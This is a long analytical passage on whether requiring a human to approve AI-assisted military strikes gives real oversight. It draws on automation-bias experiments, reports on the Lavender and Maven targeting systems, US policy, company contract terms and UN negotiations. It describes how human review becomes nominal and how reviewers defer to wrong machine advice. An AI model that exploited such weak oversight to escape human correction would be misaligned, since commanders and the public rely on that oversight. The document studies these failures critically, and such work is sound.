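Rosendorf and colleagues measured views on dignity in a follow-up survey rather than varying dignity in their experiment. A month later, they asked 836 of the same participants how far they agreed that even terrorists deserve dignity, that only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and that an automated execution device would be a more serious violation of prisoners' dignity. People who agreed more were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But many of them seemed willing to set the concern aside when the piloted drone was even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

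People's discomfort may also not be about dignity. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a piloted one, although 41 percent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing. The participants most likely to hold a firm principle are the roughly one third who kept the pilot even when the pilot was much more dangerous to civilians.

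The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues offers a clue about what would satisfy such people. It measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy with three statements, including the one about life and death discussed earlier. This opposition had almost no relation to support for military AI across all six uses (a standardized coefficient of −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect negative relation if no other factors were involved). The coefficient was −0.17 for the system that destroys units without human intervention. It was −0.08 for the three lethal uses together, and the autonomous system alone could account for most of that.

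People who object on principle to machines that kill alone therefore seem to have little extra objection to AI that finds targets or suggests attacks. They may be satisfied as long as a human is involved somewhere in the process, even if that person's role is unspecified. That would benefit an army whose human oversight is only nominal, but the respondents read nothing about how the overseers do their work.

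Kneer and Christen's experiment is a poor test of any such principle. Participants thought it about equally wrong for an AI and for a human to bomb the surrendering soldiers, but this is a war crime whoever commits it, so ratings on the seven-point scale had little room to rise further if participants thought leaving it to a machine made it worse. A lawful strike on a real launcher would be a better test.

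### Approval as permission

An approval can also matter because of who gives it. Soldiers kill under orders, and people may judge a strike partly by whether it went through the proper channels. If so, an officer's approval should make the strike more acceptable even to people who know that she checked nothing. Her rank and role would count for more than what she can see, so giving her better information would add little.

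*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2017) provides the most relevant evidence, from three survey studies of the dilemma described earlier. A strike endangers a child, and canceling it risks a terrorist attack. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI makes the choice, and superiors have approved the strike in every version. More than 80 percent of the participants included in the analysis said the agent should launch, whether it was human or machine.

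People thought the human pilot and the machines should all launch, but they blamed only the pilot more for canceling than for launching. Simple disagreement with canceling can't explain this, because it would have increased blame for the machines too. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see the pilot as part of a chain of command, where superiors' approval gives pilots a justification for launching that they lack if they cancel. People less readily see a machine as part of a chain of command, so they explain and justify its actions differently.

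If that is right, it is a problem for the idea that approval makes machine killing legitimate. The machines had the same approval as the pilot, but it did not seem to excuse them for launching as it did the pilot. Approval from a superior may protect the humans who act on it more than it improves the public's view of a machine. In the truck case, it might help the officer, who followed a procedure her commander approved, without making the drone any more acceptable.

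This is only a suggestion, because Malle and colleagues never varied the approval. To measure its effect, they would have needed a version in which the superiors gave no view or left the choice to the pilot. The comparison between humans and machines is also imperfect, because the findings about machines come only from respondents who were comfortable making moral judgments about them, which was 72 percent for the AI and 51 percent for the autonomous drone. Few people are likely to have the same difficulty with a human pilot. The groups that judged the machines therefore lack many of the people who think a machine can't be a moral agent at all, while the group that judged the pilot probably still includes them, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups are alike.

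Permission from superiors may also discourage an officer from refusing, because it protects her from blame only if she approves. She may take the blame alone if she refuses wrongly, and if she rightly spares a truck carrying pipes, probably nobody outside her unit will ever hear about it.

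## How much approving humans change what machines do

An officer who expects blame for refusing a strike has a reason to approve it, but she may still stop a wrong attack when she sees one. Researchers have tested people in roughly her position by giving them advice from a machine, some of it deliberately wrong. In some experiments most participants deferred to random advice, while in others they ignored it. The result seems to depend largely on whether they could check the machine's answer themselves.

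### Too much trust and too little

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. People make errors of *commission* when they follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as the officer would if she approved the strike while her own video showed pipes. They make errors of *omission* when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a family walking up to the truck. The opposite failing, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

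Both failings have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries mistook friendly aircraft for threats, killing three people. The automated identification system made the error, and crews routinely relied on its automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the reverse happening in 1988, when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, went with their own wrong judgment.

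Human review has also prevented disasters. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported the warning as a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. Petrov had reasons to doubt the warning that were independent of the satellites. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had picked up nothing. An officer who sees only the words "rocket launcher" has no such independent reason to doubt them.

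### Friend or foe

Famous cases can't show how often reviewers catch mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to measuring this with an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their own answer.

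Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew least about AI did so about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a little more knowledge and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. These figures include changes for the better, so they measure the advice's influence rather than its harm.

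The participants were also bad at the task. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, they averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice, so the experiment may be weak evidence about trained analysts.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of answers right during practice, against 52 percent for the comparison group. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, the cadets were also less likely to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. After adjustment for other differences, they did so in 8.3 percent of the rounds with wrong advice,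 compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

These aren't yet detection rates, because someone whose first answer was wrong could agree with the AI. If first answers were about as accurate as in practice, cadets given wrong advice would have finished with the right answer about 69 percent of the time, and the public about 34 percent. The cadets' figure is close to the 60 percent of errors that the careful reviewer stops in the earlier formula, but it is probably too high, since practice was easier than the test.

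Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably overstates how often people resisted the advice. The 702 members of the public had five easier rounds each, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so about 1,560 rounds should have included AI advice. The analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Most of the supposed rejections probably came from people who were already right.

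It is unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military training, because they volunteered for a little course credit and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. But they also responded more sensibly to information about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told testing was still under way, while the comparison group changed theirs almost equally often in both cases.

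The design helped all participants in one respect, because they had to commit to an answer before hearing the machine's. An officer using a decision-support system usually sees its answer first.

### Memory against a robot

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, with 135 students and 423 people online. Each round began with eight images, shown for about two-thirds of a second each. Symbols marked half of the places shown as enemy and half as civilian. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice had no value. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

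When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds dropped from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than chance, in the second. The robot had told them it could be wrong. Its appearance hardly mattered. People changed 65 percent of their answers when a plain machine displayed its verdict as text, and 68 percent when a humanlike robot talked and made faces.

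Holbrook and colleagues didn't test soldiers, and they say that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. But the participants were in a similar position to an officer who can't check what she reads. They could no longer see the marked image, and they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers. Changing their answers was reasonable, since a machine that processes images might well have a more accurate record, but it also means that the human adds very little protection.

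Dobos and colleagues let people see the evidence. They had 81 trainee officers in Australia play a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and the trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those from an object-recognition AI system, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

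The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees seem to have trusted their own eyes. If the published estimates come from a standard logit model, then in the sharper footage of one series the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent when the stranger carried a camera, so they would have shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels did not noticeably help, but with 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

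Other military samples were easier to sway. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, by Salatino and colleagues (2025), describes cadets who played drone operators and decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders were at risk. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one, and the AI influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases. If this happens in real operations, software that leans towards attacking could lead to more attacks even though a human decides on every one.

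*Split-Second Decisions* used a similar task with cadets and officers and made some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Participants followed wrong and morally questionable recommendations more often when they had AI support, but time pressure did not strengthen this effect. Giving reviewers more time may therefore do little good if they err because they defer to the AI rather than because they are rushed.

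People also defer to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. The adviser urged them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Ten of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their choice, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot, so the robot was no more persuasive than the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so we can't tell how many would have changed their choice anyway.

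None of these military experiments reports both how many wrong proposals reviewers stop and how many right ones they refuse. *EduPanel* (2026) gives both figures for a peaceful task, in which experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10 percent of the correct ratings. The first figure rose to 51 percent when the AI had reported something that wasn't there, which is the same kind of error as mistaking pipes for a launcher. If an officer reviewed 1,000 proposed attacks, 100 of them wrong, and rejected 51 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones, she would stop 51 wrong attacks and 90 right ones. The share of wrong attacks among those carried out would fall from 10 percent to 5.7 percent.

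That would be a real improvement, but it would mean refusing many attacks and would still leave 49 wrong ones. Results like this are one reason the policy scholar Ben Green criticizes rules that rely on human oversight to make algorithms safe.

### Fewer choices, better results

A designer who distrusts human judgment can limit the human's choices. Faas and colleagues tested this with their simulated delivery drone by varying how many actions participants could choose from. Participants watched a 40-second video of each emergency. The video stopped ten seconds after an alarm sounded, and participants then had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

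People with a single selectable action decided faster than the others and crashed the drone less often in the first nine emergencies. This was almost bound to happen, because the researchers' simulated AI removed only bad actions and always left the right one available, so people with one option could only take the right action or fail to take it. People with two options did no better than people with six, so the software brought no measurable benefit until it reduced the options to one.

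People with one option rejected it in 22 of 700 decisions. People with two, four or six options rejected them all even less often, in 11, 6 and 11 of 700 decisions. People with one option felt less responsible for the unavoidable crash at the end, and felt that they had understood less and had contributed less to the crash. But they didn't hold the AI's developer any more responsible.

Faas and colleagues see a conflict between safety and responsibility, and they are right about machines that err as rarely as theirs. The conflict is different for a weapon that sometimes mistakes pipes for rockets. Software that gives the officer only one option could make her faster and would make her more accurate whenever it was right, but when it was wrong, the only useful thing she could do would be to refuse. The drone experiment can't show whether people would refuse in time, because refusing never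 saved the drone.

### Who feels responsible

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. In four studies with about 300 to 600 participants each, people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. The story didn't say which member was at fault.

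When participants imagined being the human on the team, they accepted more responsibility if their teammate was an AI. In the first study they gave themselves 47.8 points out of 100 with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one, and in two later studies the difference was about 10 points. Participants who judged somebody else's team also held the human more responsible if the teammate was an AI, by 9 to 14 points. This seems to be because people saw the AI as less autonomous, and so less able to choose otherwise.

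Salatino and colleagues' cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with an AI than when they worked alone, while the bank studies compared an AI teammate with a human one. The findings could both be right if people feel most responsible alone, less responsible with a machine, and least responsible with another person. In the drone experiment, people also felt less responsible when the machine left them no choice. The bank stories never said how much choice the human had, so participants could assume it was a lot.

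None of these studies shows that an officer who feels responsible will check the machine's advice more carefully. In *Split-Second Decisions*, participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI. They seemed to take some responsibility back when its advice was wrong, but they still made the wrong choice more often than they would have without it.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Evidence from real wars is much thinner, and most of it comes from people with something to defend or expose. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the investigation, as quoted in Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or to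 look at the raw intelligence. One source said that humans often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that Lavender had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. Ynetnews reports that, according to intelligence sources, the army approved Lavender's extensive use after a random sample put its accuracy at 90 percent. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking a target's sex would catch the mistake only when the person was a woman. A man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would pass the check however long an officer spent on it.

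The army rejects this account and denies using AI to identify militants. It calls Lavender a database and says, in a reply quoted by The Conversation, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly compatible, since in both a human acts after the software has done an initial analysis. The accounts could also both be true because the army's reply describes what analysts are supposed to do, while the source described what one officer did.

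Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". They say Lavender's use instead reflected how much confidence in a target commanders required. If so, the commander who set that threshold may have had more effect on who died than any reviewer did. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, a problem that reading the same data carefully would not fix. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to them.

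If officers did spend only 20 seconds on each target, they could have spent longer despite the length of the list. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Twenty people could have given each name ten minutes and finished in less than eight weeks. Reviewing a list of this length would therefore have been feasible with a modest staff, although an Israeli intelligence officer told Middle East Eye that it was "not feasible at all" for a human to review every AI-generated target. A real list changes daily, though, and properly investigating one person can take far longer than ten minutes.

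### A thousand targets in a day

For the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, the most often cited figure is the pace of strikes, not the time spent reviewing each target. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Maven combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues write that it brought information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

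A pace of 1,000 targets a day doesn't by itself prove that the review was nominal. One person reviewing them all without sleeping would have about 86 seconds for each, but twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could spend about 29 minutes on each, longer than the careful officer in the truck case spent watching her video.

Twenty is a plausible number. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. Two thousand people working through the same day would have had 48 hours of labor for each target, while twenty would have had 29 minutes. Some of the lost labor was surely clerical work that software does better, but some of it may have been people noticing that something was wrong.

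The true review time could be longer or shorter than 29 minutes. Planners may have examined many of the targets weeks before the war, and one review may have covered several targets on the same base. But if twenty analysts passed everything to one general for approval, the general had only 86 seconds for each target. To judge whether the review was real, one would need to know who could refuse, what they saw and how often they refused.

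The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed about 120 children, shows why the information that human approvers receive matters as much as the time they have to review it. Newsweek describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

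Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. In that statement, he did not say what the human could see or had time to check.

If outdated intelligence did cause the strike, a reviewer could have spent the full 29 minutes on a file that wrongly described the school as a military site and found no reason to object. With a recent picture of children in the yard, the reviewer might have seen the mistake in 20 seconds. The reported warnings also raise the possibility that somebody noticed a problem but had no way to stop the attack.

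## What military rules and company terms require of the human

None of the main military rules, treaty texts or contracts of 2026 requires a human to approve every attack, although about three in four Americans tell pollsters they want such a rule. Most of these documents would also allow a human approval that has no effect on whether the attack goes ahead. They could require much more by obliging an army to give its reviewers recent pictures, enough time to study them and the power to stop an attack.

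### Approving the weapon rather than the strike

American policy rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the revision left that wording unchanged. American diplomats have built their position at the UN around the phrase.

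The phrase can't mean that a human must approve each strike, because the directive also sets out a process for authorizing weapons that attack without further human action. A commander who sends the drone into a small area for two hours may have exercised all the judgment the directive requires, even if nobody sees the truck before the drone dives.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon itself before formal development and again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must break off the attack or get further input from its operator. The deputy secretary can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need.

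Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Their software may find potential targets and show them to an operator, as long as she decides which to select. An army could take a drone that attacks on its own, remove that mode, add an officer who has four seconds to decide and only the words "rocket launcher" to go on, and argue that the drone no longer needs senior approval. Officials might answer that such an officer isn't selecting anything. But the directive sets no minimum for what she must know before her click counts as a selection, so it gives weapon developers a clearer reason to add a human than to inform her.

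The rule about appropriate judgment still covers her weapon. In practice it comes with requirements for her screen, which must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system, and offer clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements concern only the machine, not the truck. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit and explain, but those people could be engineers who never see a strike.

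The directive sets no minimum time either, and it leaves "appropriate" undefined. An official could therefore accept four seconds as appropriate, though another could reasonably refuse, given what American diplomats have said about reflexive button-pressing.

The directive also exempts systems that aren't weapons, which would seem to leave out decision-support software at headquarters and much of what Maven does.

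### What the January memo changed

In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the American military to become an "AI-first" force. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

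The public text of the memo, Department of War (2026), doesn't support that claim, since it mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. American diplomats were still defending the directive's standard in Geneva in March 2026. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani that the Lieber Institute published in May 2026, treats the directive as current policy.

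Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern. The memo sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so the board can apparently waive the directive's reviews. The memo also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo, which states that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of the memo's lead projects is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", with no mention of who approves what the agents propose.

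The memo also has a classified annex, which could contain more about autonomous weapons. On the published evidence, the requirement of human judgment was still in place after January, but officials had gained several ways to loosen the checks that support it.

### Anthropic's red line and OpenAI's terms

In his memo, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications. Anthropic, which had such policies, refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

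The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February. Human Rights Watch reports that Hegseth directed officials the same day to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and that the department quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". Mako and Al-Thani report for the Lieber Institute that the OpenAI agreement also referred to existing policy requirements for human control, a detail Human Rights Watch leaves out.

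Both descriptions can be true, because a contract can permit every lawful use and still refer to policies that restrict some of those uses. But neither account quotes the contract, and both date from the first five months of 2026, so they can't show whether the parties had changed their terms by December.

As Human Rights Watch describes it, Anthropic's red line covers weapons that select and engage targets "with no human involvement". The officer with four seconds is involved, so the red line would allow her drone. It would also allow a decision-support system whose lists an officer approves after a glance. The reported use of Claude within Maven, with a human making the final decision, fits this reading. The company insisted on a human's presence, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it asked for a minimum of time or information.

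OpenAI's terms seem looser about whether a human must be present. If a fully autonomous weapon is lawful and passes the Pentagon's own review, "any lawful use" appears to cover it. The reference to human control adds only what Pentagon policy already requires, which under Directive 3000.09 is an appropriate level of human judgment. The Pentagon, OpenAI's customer, writes that policy and could relax it without asking the company, unless the contract fixes the version in force at signing.

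The difference matters a good deal for a drone that attacks on its own, but it would not matter for the driver in the truck case, because neither company's terms, as these accounts describe them, would stop an officer from approving the strike in four seconds.

### "Judgment" or "control"

Delegates have had the same dispute over wording at the UN talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can remove a word. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

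American diplomats give several reasons for opposing a fixed standard of human control. They argue that the laws of war already require human judgment where it matters most, in telling soldiers from civilians, weighing expected harm to civilians against military gain, and taking precautions. They say a fixed standard would put armies that obey it at a disadvantage against enemies that don't. It would also ignore the differences between weapons, since a system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input at the moment of firing than a weapon circling over a crowded city. Finally, they argue that too much attention to technical control of the machine could obscure the responsibility of the people who use it.

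Differences between weapons are a good reason not to require hands-on control of every shot, since such a rule would ignore the limits a commander can set in advance. But that objection applies only to one crude version of control. The UN draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", already allows for differences between a base and a city.

"Good faith" is an easy standard to meet. The officer in the truck case met it because she honestly believed the words on her screen, even though the driver died. "Care" might demand more of her, or of the army that gave her four seconds. Mako and Al-Thani, though fairly sympathetic to the American position, concede that such a flexible standard could become "more formal than substantive", and they suggest minimum review protocols and stricter control for high-risk functions.

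Choosing the word "control" wouldn't guarantee real oversight either. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the laws of war, but its delegate said in September that each state should decide what forms and methods of control to use, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A state could then decide that a click is enough. An officer who can call off the drone but sees only two words has control, but not enough information to judge whether to use it.

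### What the states agreed

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft gave the phrase some content. Under the draft, states should make sure that a human assesses the legal obligations and that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They should also make sure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that somebody can deactivate it in time. Other measures include providing understandable interfaces and reducing automation bias "as much as possible". The draft doesn't require anyone to approve an attack. Its conditions apply mostly to the commander and the machine, so an army could not meet them just by assigning an officer to press a button.

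By July the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep those words and the detailed measures on human control. It also asked them to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, because other targets can change status. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it. Restricting targets this way protects people on the bus without relying on anyone to notice the change.

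The expert group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September, after a week of cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text still affirms that the law requires human control and judgment, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or design and development. Of the terms in the draft, explainability came closest to requiring that the human be able to learn why the machine chose a target.

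A smaller change bears directly on nominal oversight. The day before adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that the matter "can be understood". His remarks are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The old wording would have required somebody to understand the weapon, but an army can satisfy the new wording by supplying a good manual.

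The position of the word "human" was also in dispute. In a statement of 4 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to put "human" before both "judgment" and "control". That evening, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate gave the agreed wording as "control and human judgment", a phrase that could allow control by software. Türkiye added that it did not read the phrase as setting a new legal standard or requiring constant, direct human control.

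The text also covers only weapons that can attack without an operator, so it leaves out a drone that physically cannot dive until an officer approves, however little she knows about the truck. As with the American directive, an army could avoid the requirements by adding a nominal overseer. A bill in the US Congress closes this gap by defining an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the "or" means the definition includes a drone that finds the truck by itself and then waits for a click.

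In November the convention's review conference had to decide what to do with the September text. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to turn it into a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. JURIST reports that on 21 November the conference gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument but left its legal status open. At the start of December 2026, therefore, only the general laws of war apply, and no treaty devoted to autonomous weapons specifies how much time an officer must have, what she must see or whether she must be there at all.

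| Text | Human role required | Demands on time, information or authority |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels" of judgment | No minimum time; an understandable screen showing the system's status; a way to switch functions off |
| Department of War memo (January 2026) | None stated | None in the public text |
| Anthropic's red line, as Human Rights Watch describes it | Some human involvement in selecting and engaging targets | None described |
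| OpenAI's terms, as the Lieber Institute describes them | Whatever law and Pentagon policy require | None described beyond that policy |
| GGE on LAWS draft (December 2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | No minimum time; effects that those responsible can anticipate and control; timely deactivation |
| UN expert group's final text (September 2026), as its chair and Human Rights Watch describe it | Control and human judgment | Use and effects that people can understand; no reference to explainability |

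## The argument that the requirement serves moral intuition more than it changes outcomes

Most of the rules and contracts of 2026 would let an army put an officer in front of a screen with four seconds and the words "rocket launcher" to go on. Her approval may still reassure the public, and if the driver dies over a load of pipes, people will probably blame her. These points combine into an argument against requiring a human in the loop:

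1. A human's presence makes people more willing to accept machine killing, or gives them a human to blame for it.
2. These judgments depend little on how good the human's oversight is.
3. The oversight that armies provide to meet the requirement is often nominal.
4. The requirement therefore does more to legitimate machine killing than to prevent wrong killing.

Someone can accept this argument and still think that careful oversight saves lives, because the objection is to a rule that an army can satisfy without careful oversight.

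### Who makes the argument

The best-known version of this argument concerns civil government rather than war. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require. Green concludes that the policies legitimize faulty algorithms without fixing them and let vendors and agencies avoid answering for the harm. He infers from the failure of oversight that the policies give false reassurance, so the premises about what the public thinks need separate evidence.

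*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticizes regulators for repeatedly adding a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses without deciding what the human is for. It takes no side on whether machines should make weighty decisions. It lists nine roles the human might play, and one person can fill several. The table applies this list to the truck strike.

| Role | What it would mean in the truck strike | Could an officer with four seconds and two words do it? |
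|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Refusing because the truck carries pipes | No |
| Resilience | Stopping the drone when its software breaks down | Only if her screen shows the breakdown |
| Justificatory | Explaining why the army attacked this truck | No, beyond repeating the two words |
| Dignitary | Treating the driver as a person and not as data | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answering for the driver's death | Yes, though unfairly |
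| Stand-in | Showing that the army has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slowing the attacks down | Barely |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a soldier's job from going to a machine | Yes |
| Interface | Passing the machine's results on to other people | Yes |

The jobs a human overseer can do mostly help the army, the public or herself, but the driver needs her to correct the machine's errors. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins.

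The neuroscientist Uri Maoz makes a more radical version of the argument in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), the Italian edition of an essay for MIT Technology Review. He calls it an illusion that humans can intervene in a war based on AI, because nobody fully understands how the AI works inside. According to a reply, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, Maoz regards the debate about humans in the loop as a comforting distraction from an "intention gap" between AI systems and their users.

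If Maoz is right, even ten minutes of video wouldn't give the officer real oversight. That seems too strong in the case of the truck, because she can look at the pipes without knowing why the software mistook them for a launcher. Maoz's worry fits better when software marks a person as a militant by combining many pieces of data, and the reviewer has nothing comparable to look at.

### Acceptance and blame

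The argument's premise is that a human's presence affects whether people accept a machine killing or whom they blame for it. The evidence on acceptance is hard to interpret, because the surveys and experiments that added a human also changed how much the human controlled or what the weapon did. The evidence on blame is better, and someone defending the argument could say that it is enough to make the premise true.

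But the conclusion is about legitimacy, and the public can blame the officer without approving of the drone. When Rosendorf and colleagues told Americans that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings, support for the autonomous drone didn't measurably rise.

Blame could still help the weapon indirectly, by sparing the people who built and bought it. Crootof and colleagues describe a naval case. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. A new navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer the steering between stations by accident. The notice showing which station had control was so small that neither of two helmsmen realized the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly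 half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. (It later agreed to replace the touchscreens with physical controls, after surveying its crews.)

Boeing had less success in blaming the pilots. Two of its 737 Max planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found a design flaw in the automated flight control system, and regulators found that Boeing had misled them about it. One difference may be that the Navy was judging its own purchase, while Boeing faced regulators, prosecutors and Congress. An army investigating its own drone strike would be in the same position as the Navy.

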